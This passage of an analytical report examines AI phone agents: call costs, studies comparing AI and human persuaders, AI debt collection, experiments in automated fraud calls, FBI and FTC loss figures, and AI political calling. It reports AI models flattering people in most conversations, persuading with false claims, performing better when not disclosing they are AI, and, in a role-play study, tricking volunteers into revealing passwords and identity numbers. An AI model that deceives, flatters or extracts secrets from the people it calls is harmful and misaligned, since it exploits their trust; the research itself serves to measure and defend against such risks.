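A legitimate business can try to raise its answer rate with branded calling, which shows a verified company name on the recipient's screen. The fee is $0.10 per call on Retell's older price list. At a 10% answer rate, that adds $1 to the cost of each answered call, more than tripling it. Branding can still pay for itself if it brings in enough valuable conversations. A clinic might save more than a dollar by preventing one missed appointment, but a company selling cheap subscriptions by phone probably could not recover the fee.

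Fraudsters also have to get the money out. Herley counts a stolen bank password as a failure if the thief cannot make an irreversible transfer, and notes that emptying accounts requires recruiting and managing "mules", people who pass on stolen money. If banks stopped half of all fraudulent transfers, V would halve and the break-even success rate would double for both human and AI callers.

Penalties that applied only to artificial voices could cancel AI's cost advantage. At the prices in the table, an expected penalty of about five cents per dial would make the default agent as expensive as an American telemarketer who talks for every paid minute. The expected penalty is close to zero, however, for a caller nobody can trace.

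### Whether volume or conversation will increase more

Cheap AI could lead to more calls, or to more conversation on the same number of calls. Monthly robocall totals aren't enough to tell which is happening. If the main effect is more calls, dials should rise while the length and success rate of answered calls stay about the same. If the main effect is more conversation, more unsolicited calls should last beyond the first half-minute, and sales or losses per answered call should rise even if the number of dials does not.

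Callers may accept a lower success rate to get more prospects, or the reverse. The chief executive of Nutun's South African business, quoted by ITWeb, said that adjusting how harsh Zoey was worked well on some debts. A slightly smaller share of prospective payments succeeded, but there were more of them, and the company ended up with more money. When Nutun instead concentrated on the people most likely to pay, its success rate was far better but it had far fewer prospects. The fraudsters Herley described faced the same choice.

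Settling the question would take monthly records of calls dialed, calls answered, call lengths and outcomes, split by whether the caller was a person, a recording or an AI agent. Phone companies know how long calls last. Suppliers such as Retell know which calls their agents made and often the outcomes, and banks know which customers reported a theft after a call. A regulator could match these records by calling number and date, and compare similar campaigns before and after they switched to AI.

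## Whether an AI voice persuades

Because an AI agent costs so much less than an American telemarketer, it can be much less persuasive and still pay for itself. If it persuades as well as a person, there will be little reason to keep paying people to make the calls. Experiments so far have had mixed results. In typed conversations, AI has been more persuasive than some of the best human persuaders researchers could recruit, but on the Chinese lender's debt-collection calls, older AI callers did worse than people.

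### AI against expert persuaders in text

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers measured a persuader's effect as the shift in opinion beyond the shift in the control group.

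For the human side, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. The AI systems had a larger lead over the other groups, at 5.6 points over the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary people, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 8.2 over ordinary people who weren't selected this way.

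There is little evidence that the AI won only because the humans argued like debaters, when stories or sympathetic listening would have worked better. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts, and the AI still did 6.0 points better than those persuaders. Among people who started out opposed, the AI persuaded 48% to support the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

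In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) raised it by 21.3 pence.

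Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, and the canvassers, who normally make their case out loud, had to type it.

### The AI at human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, or roughly 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this mattered by instructing the AI to keep its replies about as long as a debater's and having the chat platform delay each one by about a minute and a half. Meanwhile, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point.

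The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The estimated difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when slowed. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell only about half as much. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also led by Hackenburg, had found that the number of checkable claims predicts how much a conversation changes people's opinions.

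How much a speaker says can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' average conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they made only four or five, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. The test also shortened and slowed the replies at the same time, so it can't separate the effect of saying less from the effect of making someone wait.

False claims changed participants' opinions about as much as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, and whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People on a phone call are unlikely to do better, because they have no text to reread or look up.

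### What would change on a phone call

Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, so the figures in this part are inferred from their results. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so the AI's average reply of 294 words would take about two minutes to say. Few people who answer an unexpected call would listen that long without interrupting or hanging up. A phone agent therefore has to use far fewer words than the typed AI, which was ahead because of the volume it produced. The phone agent can still speak much faster than the slowed AI, which produced about 36 words a minute.

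That speaking rate can be checked against recorded conversations from an experiment in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), in which people talked aloud with an AI. The conversations averaged 10.4 minutes and about 1,310 words, or 126 words a minute for both speakers combined, including pauses. At that pace, a 14-minute call would contain about 1,770 words, and an agent that did half the talking would say about 880 of them.

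The table compares that estimate with the text results. Words per conversation are the average reply length multiplied by the average number of replies. The range of claims for the spoken agent assumes that its density of claims falls between that of the unrestricted AI, which is lower, and that of the slowed AI, which is higher.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Words per conversation | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect on opinion compared with the unrestricted AI |
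|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI, typing | 294 | about 1,900 | about 37 | – |
| Slowed AI, typing | 55 | about 350 | about 12 | 4.2 points lower |
| Coached debaters, typing | 59 | about 280 | 4 or 5 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI agent on a 14-minute call (estimate) | varies | about 880 | 17 to 30 | not tested |

On these figures, a spoken agent could say more than twice as much as the slowed AI and a little under half as much as the unrestricted one. If persuasion depends on how much an AI says, the spoken agent's effect on opinion should fall between theirs.

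But a human caller speeds up as well. A debater who types 34 words a minute can talk at 150, so the switch to the phone lets a human say more in the same time, even as it reduces how much the AI can say. The AI would keep one advantage, because it can produce a relevant fact without stopping to think. A human caller would not have the minute and a half that the debaters had to compose each reply. A good AI agent and a skilled person would most likely be about equally persuasive, with the AI perhaps ahead on subjects that depend on facts.

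Rapport might still make voice more persuasive than text, since a human voice can convey warmth that a chat window can't. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they cite large studies that found political messages only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and no gain in persuasion from adding sympathetic listening to video conversations.

Most unsolicited calls are also much shorter than 14 minutes. In a three-minute call, the length assumed in the cost examples above, an agent doing half the talking would say about 190 words, fewer than in one of the typed AI's average replies.

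### Experiments with spoken AI

In 2024, before it had any full-duplex model, OpenAI compared how well an AI voice and human voices persuade people. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model, describes a test on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Participants either held a spoken conversation or listened to a recorded clip, and the researchers measured how much their stated party preference changed. AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones, and AI clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. A week later, the AI's effect had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for conversations and slightly below zero for clips.

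This result only weakly supports the inference that speech takes away AI's lead, because GPT-4o is an old model that OpenAI has since retired, and a preference between two familiar parties is hard to change by any means.

Frantzi and colleagues also used GPT-4o, gave it a synthetic voice, and let people interrupt it. They asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. One group then talked with an AI told to argue that it had not gone far enough, a second with an AI told to argue that it had gone too far, and a third with an AI that had no assigned position. The control group only recorded their own views.

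The AI that argued "not far enough" moved opinion 0.96 points in that direction, nearly a tenth of the scale. The one that argued "too far" moved it 0.38 points the other way. The AI with no assigned position moved opinion 0.37 points towards "not far enough". None of the instructions told the model to persuade anyone, and its replies were limited to about 90 words, so short spoken turns are enough to shift an opinion. The experiment had no human speaker for comparison and no follow-up.

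The difference between the two arguing groups seems to come from how the model handled disagreement. It addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued "not far enough", but only 24.5% when it argued "too far", where it also hedged or changed the subject more often. Some of this may be specific to the topic or to GPT-4o, but it suggests that an operator can't assume an agent will argue equally well for whatever it has to sell.

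In every group, the model flattered people in nearly 90% of conversations or more, either by agreeing with them or by softening its disagreement to spare their feelings. People rated those conversations as more pleasant and more persuasive, but their opinions moved no further. A company that judges its phone agent by how much customers like the call could badly misjudge how well it persuades.

Much larger spoken experiments exist, but they compare AI voices with each other. Preece's *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* describes an experiment at Brigham Young University in which 4,300 people spoke by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, and participants were randomly assigned a male or female voice. The voice's gender made no difference overall, but female voices did worse when they took positions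 that clashed with stereotypes about women. Male voices showed no similar disadvantage.

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments on 123,946 outgoing calls, under conditions closer to ordinary business. No voice worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one, plain statements did better than questions, and the apparent age of the voice had no overall effect. The best choice depended on the customer's gender, the price of the product, the size of the city and whether the call came on a weekday. An operator with thousands of AI calls a day can test such combinations quickly by changing the voice, which a call centre can't do with human staff.

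*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) includes a small spoken test of GPT-5, the newest model in any of these spoken tests. Twenty-four people spoke with it for four turns each, and their beliefs moved significantly more than those of a control group (p = 0.002). The sample is too small to show how large the effect would be in general, and the participants could read a transcript on screen as they talked.

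In the study, about half of the participants barely changed their views. The rest shifted considerably in the early turns, then drifted partway back. If phone calls follow the same pattern, a short call might have much of the effect of a long one, and the limit on volume would matter less than it appears to in the table.

### An AI seller against human sellers

One study compared a spoken AI agent with human sales professionals. Researchers at the software company Amity built a Thai-speaking telesales agent on the audio version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They sampled about 1,000 recorded sales calls, picked out the best ones and turned what the sellers did into written instructions for the model (Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues, 2025, *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*).

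The agent and a human seller each handled the same scripted customers: a cooperative one, one who doubted the price and one with a complaint. Seven evaluators scored the recordings on 22 criteria without knowing which seller was the machine. The agent matched the human at introducing itself and explaining the product. It scored lower on pushing towards a sale and answering objections, especially with the two difficult customers.

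Part of the problem was the instructions, which stressed politeness so heavily that the agent kept giving way. A human seller would have steered a rambling customer back to the subject. The researchers rewrote the instructions and trained the model on examples of well-handled objections. Its scores for sales drive and handling objections then rose by about 20%, but it remained slightly behind the human with the most difficult customer.

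The researchers were testing their own employer's product, and the customers followed a script, so nobody could buy anything. The experiment best shows how easily an operator can fix this kind of weakness once someone has noticed it. Operators should therefore be cautious about drawing conclusions about AI callers in general from any one test of an agent.

### What borrowers did after real calls

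In their debt-collection experiments, Choi and colleagues measured how much borrowers paid after unsolicited calls. Nobody recruited the borrowers for a study or paid them to stay on the line.

A company rule created one natural experiment. The lender left nearly all overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI callers permanently and passed larger ones to human collectors by the sixth day. Borrowers just below and just above the limit were otherwise very similar. A month after the due date, AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than humans had, adjusted for how late the money came in. After a year, the gap was still about 5 points. It was widest among borrowers with poor credit scores, who presumably needed more than a reminder.

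The rule also affected how often the company called borrowers, because humans called two to four times as often as the AI in the first 25 days. The other experiment reduced this difference. For some larger debts, the company randomly assigned borrowers either to hear only from AI until the fifth day and then from humans, or to hear from humans throughout. By day five, the AI group was 12 points behind. After humans took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30, then hardly changed for the next 11 months.

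The borrowers who had started with AI callers were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. A weak first call by a human, whether from an inexperienced collector or at a weekend, had no such effect, and the company made up the loss within days.

To see where the difference arose, the researchers looked at the first call each borrower answered. People were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human caller. But the AI's conversations were 31 seconds shorter, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid on the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were also more likely to break it. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed to break one.

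How far this applies to a modern agent depends on the lender's system. The lender introduced its AI callers in 2018, well before companies built agents on large language models. Borrowers could easily tell that the voice was synthetic. The software sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as asking for more time or denying the debt, and gave the kind of answer prepared for that category. If someone shouted or complained about the calls, it moved to its closing words. The system was much closer to the scripted robots Orlov describes in Russia than to an agent built on GPT-Live-1.

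The most effective of five upgrades to the AI during the study, between August and October 2021, raised its collections over the first five days by 3 points. An AI that can discuss a borrower's circumstances would probably close more of the 12-point gap. The weakness of promises made to an AI may be harder to fix. If it comes from knowing that the caller is a machine, a better voice will help only when borrowers don't notice or haven't been told.

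An older sales trial supports that reading. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luo and co-workers in which AI callers offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal. The AI did as well as proficient human sellers when it did not say it was an AI, but its success rate fell by 80% when it disclosed this at the start. The two studies also differ in what the callers asked people to do. Accepting an offer of credit takes little persuasion, whereas paying an overdue bill costs money and involves a sense of duty, and the AI did worse than human callers on that harder task.

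### How long the effect lasts and whether people act

The effect of a conversation on people's opinions mostly fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Earlier studies of AI conversations had followed up after only one or two months.

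The donation effect faded too. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months after the first conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

This decay matters little to a debt collector or a seller, who wants payment during the call or on the same day. A political campaign would gain little from one spring call before an autumn election. Cheap agents could call again closer to the election, but Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations add to the effect or only restore it.

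A change of opinion is a poor guide to what someone will do next. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), another study Hackenburg led, measured both. It tested eight persuasion strategies in conversations that lasted about seven minutes on average. The AI persuaded people to act, for instance to sign petitions and donate money. But Hackenburg and colleagues summarise that work as showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information were less effective at producing action. For the donation experiment, they therefore had the AI explain what a single donation would achieve instead of supplying as many facts as possible.

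An AI phone agent has to talk at human speed, which limits how many facts it can present. If getting people to act depends less on the volume of facts than changing their minds does, the agent may lose less of its advantage in raising money than in changing minds. The donation experiment didn't include an AI slowed to human speed, so it can't show whether the threefold lead would hold on a phone call. The debt results give reason not to assume that it would.

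### The missing experiment

Almost everyone in the text and voice experiments had agreed to have a conversation, and most were paid for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) shows how much that can matter. In this field experiment, 3,160 American voters received a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

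Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved participants' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point on a yes-or-no vote. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change the person's mind moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was that the subject often didn't come up. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt it, 40% of the participants in the covert version never had a conversation that mentioned it.

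An AI phone caller doesn't have this problem, because it can raise its subject in the first sentence. In that respect, an AI call resembles the open conversation. But Velez and colleagues paid people to take part, while someone who answers an unexpected call can hang up at once. An agent might achieve the large effect with a willing listener, but it is not known how many people would stay on the line.

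None of the experiments described here compared a current AI agent with skilled human callers on unsolicited calls and measured what people then did. Choi and colleagues came closest, but their AI callers were scripted. OpenAI's comparison included human speakers but measured only stated preferences, and Jia and colleagues' five field experiments used real outgoing calls but no human callers. None of the studies used the full-duplex models that OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026.

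A company that already uses both AI agents and human callers could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign phone numbers to agents or people and count the payments, purchases or donations per number dialled, so that early hang-ups counted against whichever caller caused them. If human callers succeeded on 1% of answered calls and the agent on 0.8%, the standard formula gives a sample of about 35,000 answered calls per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the prices used earlier for three-minute calls, the trial would cost about $50,000 in total. At an answer rate of 10%, the agent would need to place 350,000 calls, which Nutun's Zoey could do in less than a week.

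The trial should also randomly assign the AI calls to agents that say at the start that they are AI or to agents that do not. If the 80% fall in the 2019 sales trial still holds, disclosure would eliminate most of a legal caller's sales without affecting fraudsters who stay silent. The trial should follow people for at least a year, because the Chinese lender's losses on later payments would not have shown up in a count of what people paid that week.

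## AI in phone fraud: experiments and recorded losses

Evidence on AI in phone fraud comes from role-play, listening tests, interviews with people who have worked in scam operations, and victims' reports to the authorities. Researchers cannot run real scams as experiments, because they would have to steal from people who had not agreed to take part.

### A role-played fraud

In 2024, Figueiredo and colleagues ran the first controlled test of fully automated fraud calls, using ViKing, the agent whose running costs appear above. They recruited 240 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company, received public and confidential information about it, and took three calls from the agent. In two, the agent asked only for public information. In the other, which could come first, second or third, it tried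 to get one confidential item: the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's social security number or the secretary's password. The participants did not know that the callers were machines or that one call was fraudulent.

The agent got the confidential item from 124 of the 240 volunteers, or 52%. The researchers had split the volunteers into four groups of 60 and given each group different instructions. The success rate fell from 77% in the group with no warning to 33% in the group with the strongest warning. The table shows how many people gave up each item, calculated from the researchers' counts of failed attempts.

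| What the volunteers heard beforehand | Phone number | Social security number | Password | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
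| A stronger warning, and news that phone fraudsters had already attacked the company | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The general warning barely protected the phone number, which 17 of 20 people still gave away. When the instructions listed direct phone numbers as an example of sensitive information, only 8 of 20 did. Many volunteers had apparently not thought of a phone number as a secret. The groups are small, but the results suggest that employers should name the information staff must withhold, because telling them to be careful is not enough. Adding news of earlier attacks made little difference, and the three-person gap between the last two groups could easily be chance.

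Of the 116 volunteers who kept the item safe, 61 refused outright. Another 48 stalled, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an e-mail, and the agent hung up. The other seven cases resulted from software faults and false answers. Age, gender, education and occupation made no statistically significant difference.

### Why the rates do not carry over to real victims

The volunteers had nothing to lose because the password and the company were invented, and their job in the role-play was to help callers. The 52% also excludes people who let a call go to an answering machine or did not complete the session. On a real phone, ignoring the call and hanging up are the easiest defences, and Hiya's figures suggest that most people already ignore unidentified calls.

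Other differences could make real fraud more successful. A criminal can choose whom to call, and someone who believes their savings are at risk feels pressure that a volunteer secretary does not. Real success rates could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiment, and Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying their rates directly to the real world.

The experiment also had no human callers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the AI did better or worse than a person telling the same story. Heiding and colleagues later made that comparison and found the two about equal.

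The differences between the groups are more reliable than the rates, because all the volunteers were in the same artificial situation. Warnings cut the success rate by more than half, but a third of the most strongly warned group still gave the item away. That group had only 60 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%.

### Whether people recognise a synthetic voice

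After the calls, the researchers told the volunteers that the callers had been machines and asked when they had realised. About 82% said they had known immediately or after a few exchanges, though hindsight probably inflated that figure. If 197 of the 240 volunteers recognised the AI and 124 gave up the confidential item, at least 81 must have done both. Some of them may have recognised the AI only in a later call. Others seem to have given information to a caller they knew was a machine, which is plausible because many honest businesses use automated callers.

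A listening test published in February 2026 gave a much lower estimate of people's ability to recognise AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 clips of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long, to 22 people in the United States. Two men had recorded eight of the clips, and commercial speech software had produced the other eight from the same scripts. Participants labelled each clip as human or AI, or said they were unsure, and on average they got 37.5% right.

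That score counts every "unsure" as a mistake, so comparing it with a 50% coin toss is unfair, though the researchers describe it as worse than guessing. Participants did not say "AI" more often for the synthetic clips than for the human ones, which is a better measure of whether they could tell the two apart. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

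Participants took hesitation, breathing and "ums" as signs of a person, but the researchers had scripted the same "ums" for the human and machine voices. Several took a smooth or flat delivery as a sign of a machine, which made people reading from a script seem like machines. Participants who had taken cybersecurity training got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, barely better than the average of 10 for the whole group.

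The test used stock voices, but the 2025 experiment that Orlov cites suggests the same for cloned voices. Bhatti and colleagues also cite a review of 56 papers, which found that people are inconsistent at detecting faked media in general.

The two results are consistent if people recognized ViKing as AI more from the conversation than from its voice. Volunteers complained that it interrupted them and paused before answering. In a quarter of the calls, its average delay was more than 2.1 seconds. The people who heard the 15-second clips had none of these clues, because the clips contained no replies. Full-duplex models now available to developers reduce these faults, so people on real calls may soon be little better at detecting AI than the people who heard the clips.

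### What people inside scam operations reported

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in Southeast Asian romance scams between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 held more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said that scammers used ChatGPT every day. Besides translating and drafting, the scammers used it to polish the tone of their messages. At least three-quarters of the 34 also described the use of altered faces in brief video calls. Fewer than 35% described trials in which AI wrote opening messages or helped one worker handle several chats at once.

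Nobody described a fully automated scam, or one in which AI handled the whole of the long middle stage, when the scammer wins the victim's trust. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a commercial model. Managers also kept the final stage, when the victim hands over money, for their most skilled staff.

An experiment in the same study suggests that a lack of persuasive ability did not hold AI back. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the model and four (18%) for the human. But the sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training. If the obstacle is cost instead, it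 will shrink as models get cheaper.

The interviews are a better guide to how scam compounds worked in 2025 than to phone fraud today. The compounds' scams run mainly on text messages, and the low-level workers may not have known everything managers were trying. Interviewing workers also favours operations that employ many people, because a fraud run entirely by software would leave hardly anyone for researchers to interview.

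The 2026 accounts from Orlov and Human Security, described earlier, describe something closer to automated phone fraud, but both are experts' descriptions of the trade, not findings from a court or regulator. An investigator would need a record of the whole call to prove that a theft was fully automated, because a person can take over once the victim starts to cooperate.

### What the FBI counts

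The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a separate total for AI, which the 2023 and 2024 data did not include. It lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of just over $893 million. These made up 2.2% of the year's complaints and 4.3% of its $20.9 billion in losses.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI, for example by mentioning a cloned voice, a fake video or a chatbot. A complaint about losing money in a bogus "AI trading" fund would presumably count too, even if people wrote every message and made every call.

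The table shows how often victims of five kinds of fraud mentioned AI.

| Type of fraud | Complaints that mention AI | Share of all complaints of that type | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business e-mail compromise (tricking a company into sending money) | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
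| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Most investment losses involve cryptocurrency, and these scams usually start with a text, social media, an advertisement or a dating app before the conversation moves to a messaging service. Most of the AI-related losses therefore probably had little to do with phone calls.

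Fraudsters often use phone calls for fake technical support and government impersonation, but these two scams together account for only about 3% of the AI-related losses. Victims also reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the fraudster pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice.

These figures could undercount even what victims reported. The FBI's breakdown by crime type adds up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, so it leaves out two-fifths of the AI-related complaints and about a tenth of the losses.

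The FBI also reports that investment losses of all kinds exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap between this total and the losses reported as involving AI doesn't prove that, because some of the scammers may not have used AI. But if scam workers use ChatGPT every day, as Gressel and colleagues found, AI probably played some part in far more of those losses than victims knew. They used it mostly for translation and writing, rather than to make the calls.

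### What the Federal Trade Commission counts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, sorts fraud reports by the kind of story the fraudster told. In an impostor scam, the fraudster poses as a person or organization the victim trusts, such as a relative, a bank or a government office. The FTC (2026) says people reported losing $3.5 billion to these scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. They reported losing nearly $1 billion to fake businesses and about $920 million to fake government officials.

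The total covers text messages, e-mail, social media and search results as well as phone calls, and the FTC does not say how much of it involved AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, impostors most often made contact through automated texts. In a consumer alert, the FTC (2026) attributed a 40% rise in reports of government impostors partly to messages about unpaid road tolls, a scam that requires no voice or conversation.

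Quartz (2026) reports that, for fraud in general, Americans reported losing more than $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, more than to scams that began by phone or any other contact method.

Reported losses to impostors rose by nearly 20% in 2025, while losses to all fraud rose by about 25%. If AI voices had already transformed impersonation, losses to impostors might have grown faster than losses to other fraud. The comparison is only weak evidence that they had not, because AI may have helped other kinds of fraud just as much.

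Adding the FTC and FBI totals could count the same loss twice, because a victim can report a theft to both and the FTC's database also takes in reports from other federal agencies.

### How missing reports and guesses distort the figures

Many victims never report their losses. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official says that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones. The Consumer Federation of America tried to account for unreported losses and estimated the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

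Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's. A single multiplier makes sense only if victims of AI fraud are as likely to report it as other fraud victims are. It also doesn't correct for complaints in which the victim was wrong about whether AI was used or never considered it.

Those errors matter more than they might seem to. Suppose a share q of fraud calls use an AI voice. Victims of those calls report AI with probability h, and victims of human callers report it with probability f. The share of all victims who report AI is then:

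**qh + (1 − q)f**

If people cannot tell the voices apart, h equals f and the formula reduces to f for any value of q. The number of reports would then depend on how readily people suspect AI. That number could double after a year of news stories about voice cloning, even if fraudsters' methods stayed the same.

Complaints about AI fraud are likely to include a larger share of voice-cloning cases than of cases in which an AI agent used a stock voice, because victims of cloning can get evidence beyond the sound of the voice. A grandmother who reaches her grandson after the call learns that the voice was not his and may well conclude that it was cloned. Someone who spoke to a fake bank clerk with a stock voice gets no such clue and may discover the theft without suspecting AI.

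People aged 60 and over also mention AI less often, in 1.6% of their complaints compared with 2.4% of all other complaints. Fraudsters may use AI less on older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it, but the complaints don't show which.

### Records that could identify the cause

To find out whether automation is driving losses, investigators need to know whether a person or software was talking on the calls that led to thefts. Complaint forms could help by asking for details victims know, such as the number that called, the time, the length of the conversation and whether the caller claimed to be someone they knew. A phone company could then find the call, and a supplier of AI agents could check whether its software had placed it. Matching phone, supplier and bank records, as suggested above for measuring call volume, would then also show how much money people lost to each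 kind of caller.

Records seized from a scam operation would be more direct evidence of whether people or software handled its calls. Payrolls show how many people worked there, and call logs show how many conversations were going on at once. If 20 people worked there and 300 conversations were going on at once, software would have been speaking on most of the calls. If conversations never outnumbered staff, and the operation's AI accounts contained mostly translations and draft messages, the work still depended on people.

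Voice cloning would leave different evidence from automation. The losses would fall mainly on people who thought they recognised the caller, and the supplier's records would include samples of the copied voice. An operation could use both methods, so investigators would have to record them separately instead of under a single "AI" category.

Automation makes calls cheap enough for small thefts to be worthwhile, so it should produce many more of them. The FTC official quoted by The Spokesman-Review attributes part of the increase in 2025 to a sharp rise in reported losses of $100,000 or more, which cheap calls alone would not produce. But people who lose $50 seldom report it, so banks' records of disputed payments would be better evidence of small thefts.

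Service interruptions could provide a natural experiment to test whether AI agents are conducting fraud calls. When a large supplier of AI agents goes offline for a few hours or closes a group of suspicious accounts, long calls from numbers linked to fraud should drop at once if its agents were holding the conversations. The calls should continue if people were holding them or if the fraudsters ran their own software. A police raid on a call centre would test whether people there were making the calls.

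## Political and polling calls by AI

Political calls are easier to study than phone fraud because campaigns talk to reporters, American voter records show who turned out, and researchers can choose at random which voters get a call. Two cases from the 2024 election are also well documented: an AI agent that told voters it was a machine, and a recording that imitated the president.

### The Ashley calls

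In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic city council member in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began using an AI agent called Ashley to phone likely Democratic primary voters. She was running in the primary to challenge the Republican Scott Perry for a seat in Congress. The start-up Civox built Ashley with Conversation Labs and called it the first political phone banker powered by generative AI. According to *Meet Ashley, the world’s first AI political campaign caller* (2023), the agent called thousands of voters in one weekend and used their profiles to decide which issues to raise.

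Ashley spoke more than 20 languages, which the campaign valued in a district with many refugees. When it could not answer a question, it offered to have a person get in touch. Campaign staff could read the transcripts, look for common themes and follow up with voters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023).

Civox's phone agent, Ashley, disclosed that it was an AI and that it was recording the call. According to an Associated Press report carried by iNFOnews, Civox chose a machine-like voice because people in its tests preferred it to more realistic ones. One voter, David Fish, knew at once that Ashley wasn't human and said he liked that it "didn't try to fool me".

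A spokesperson for Daniels told the Associated Press that some voters had thorough conversations, but many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's chatbot. In a demonstration for reporters, Ashley described Daniels's policies accurately but called Cheetos "health-conscious" when asked about snacks. It also paused for a few seconds before each reply.

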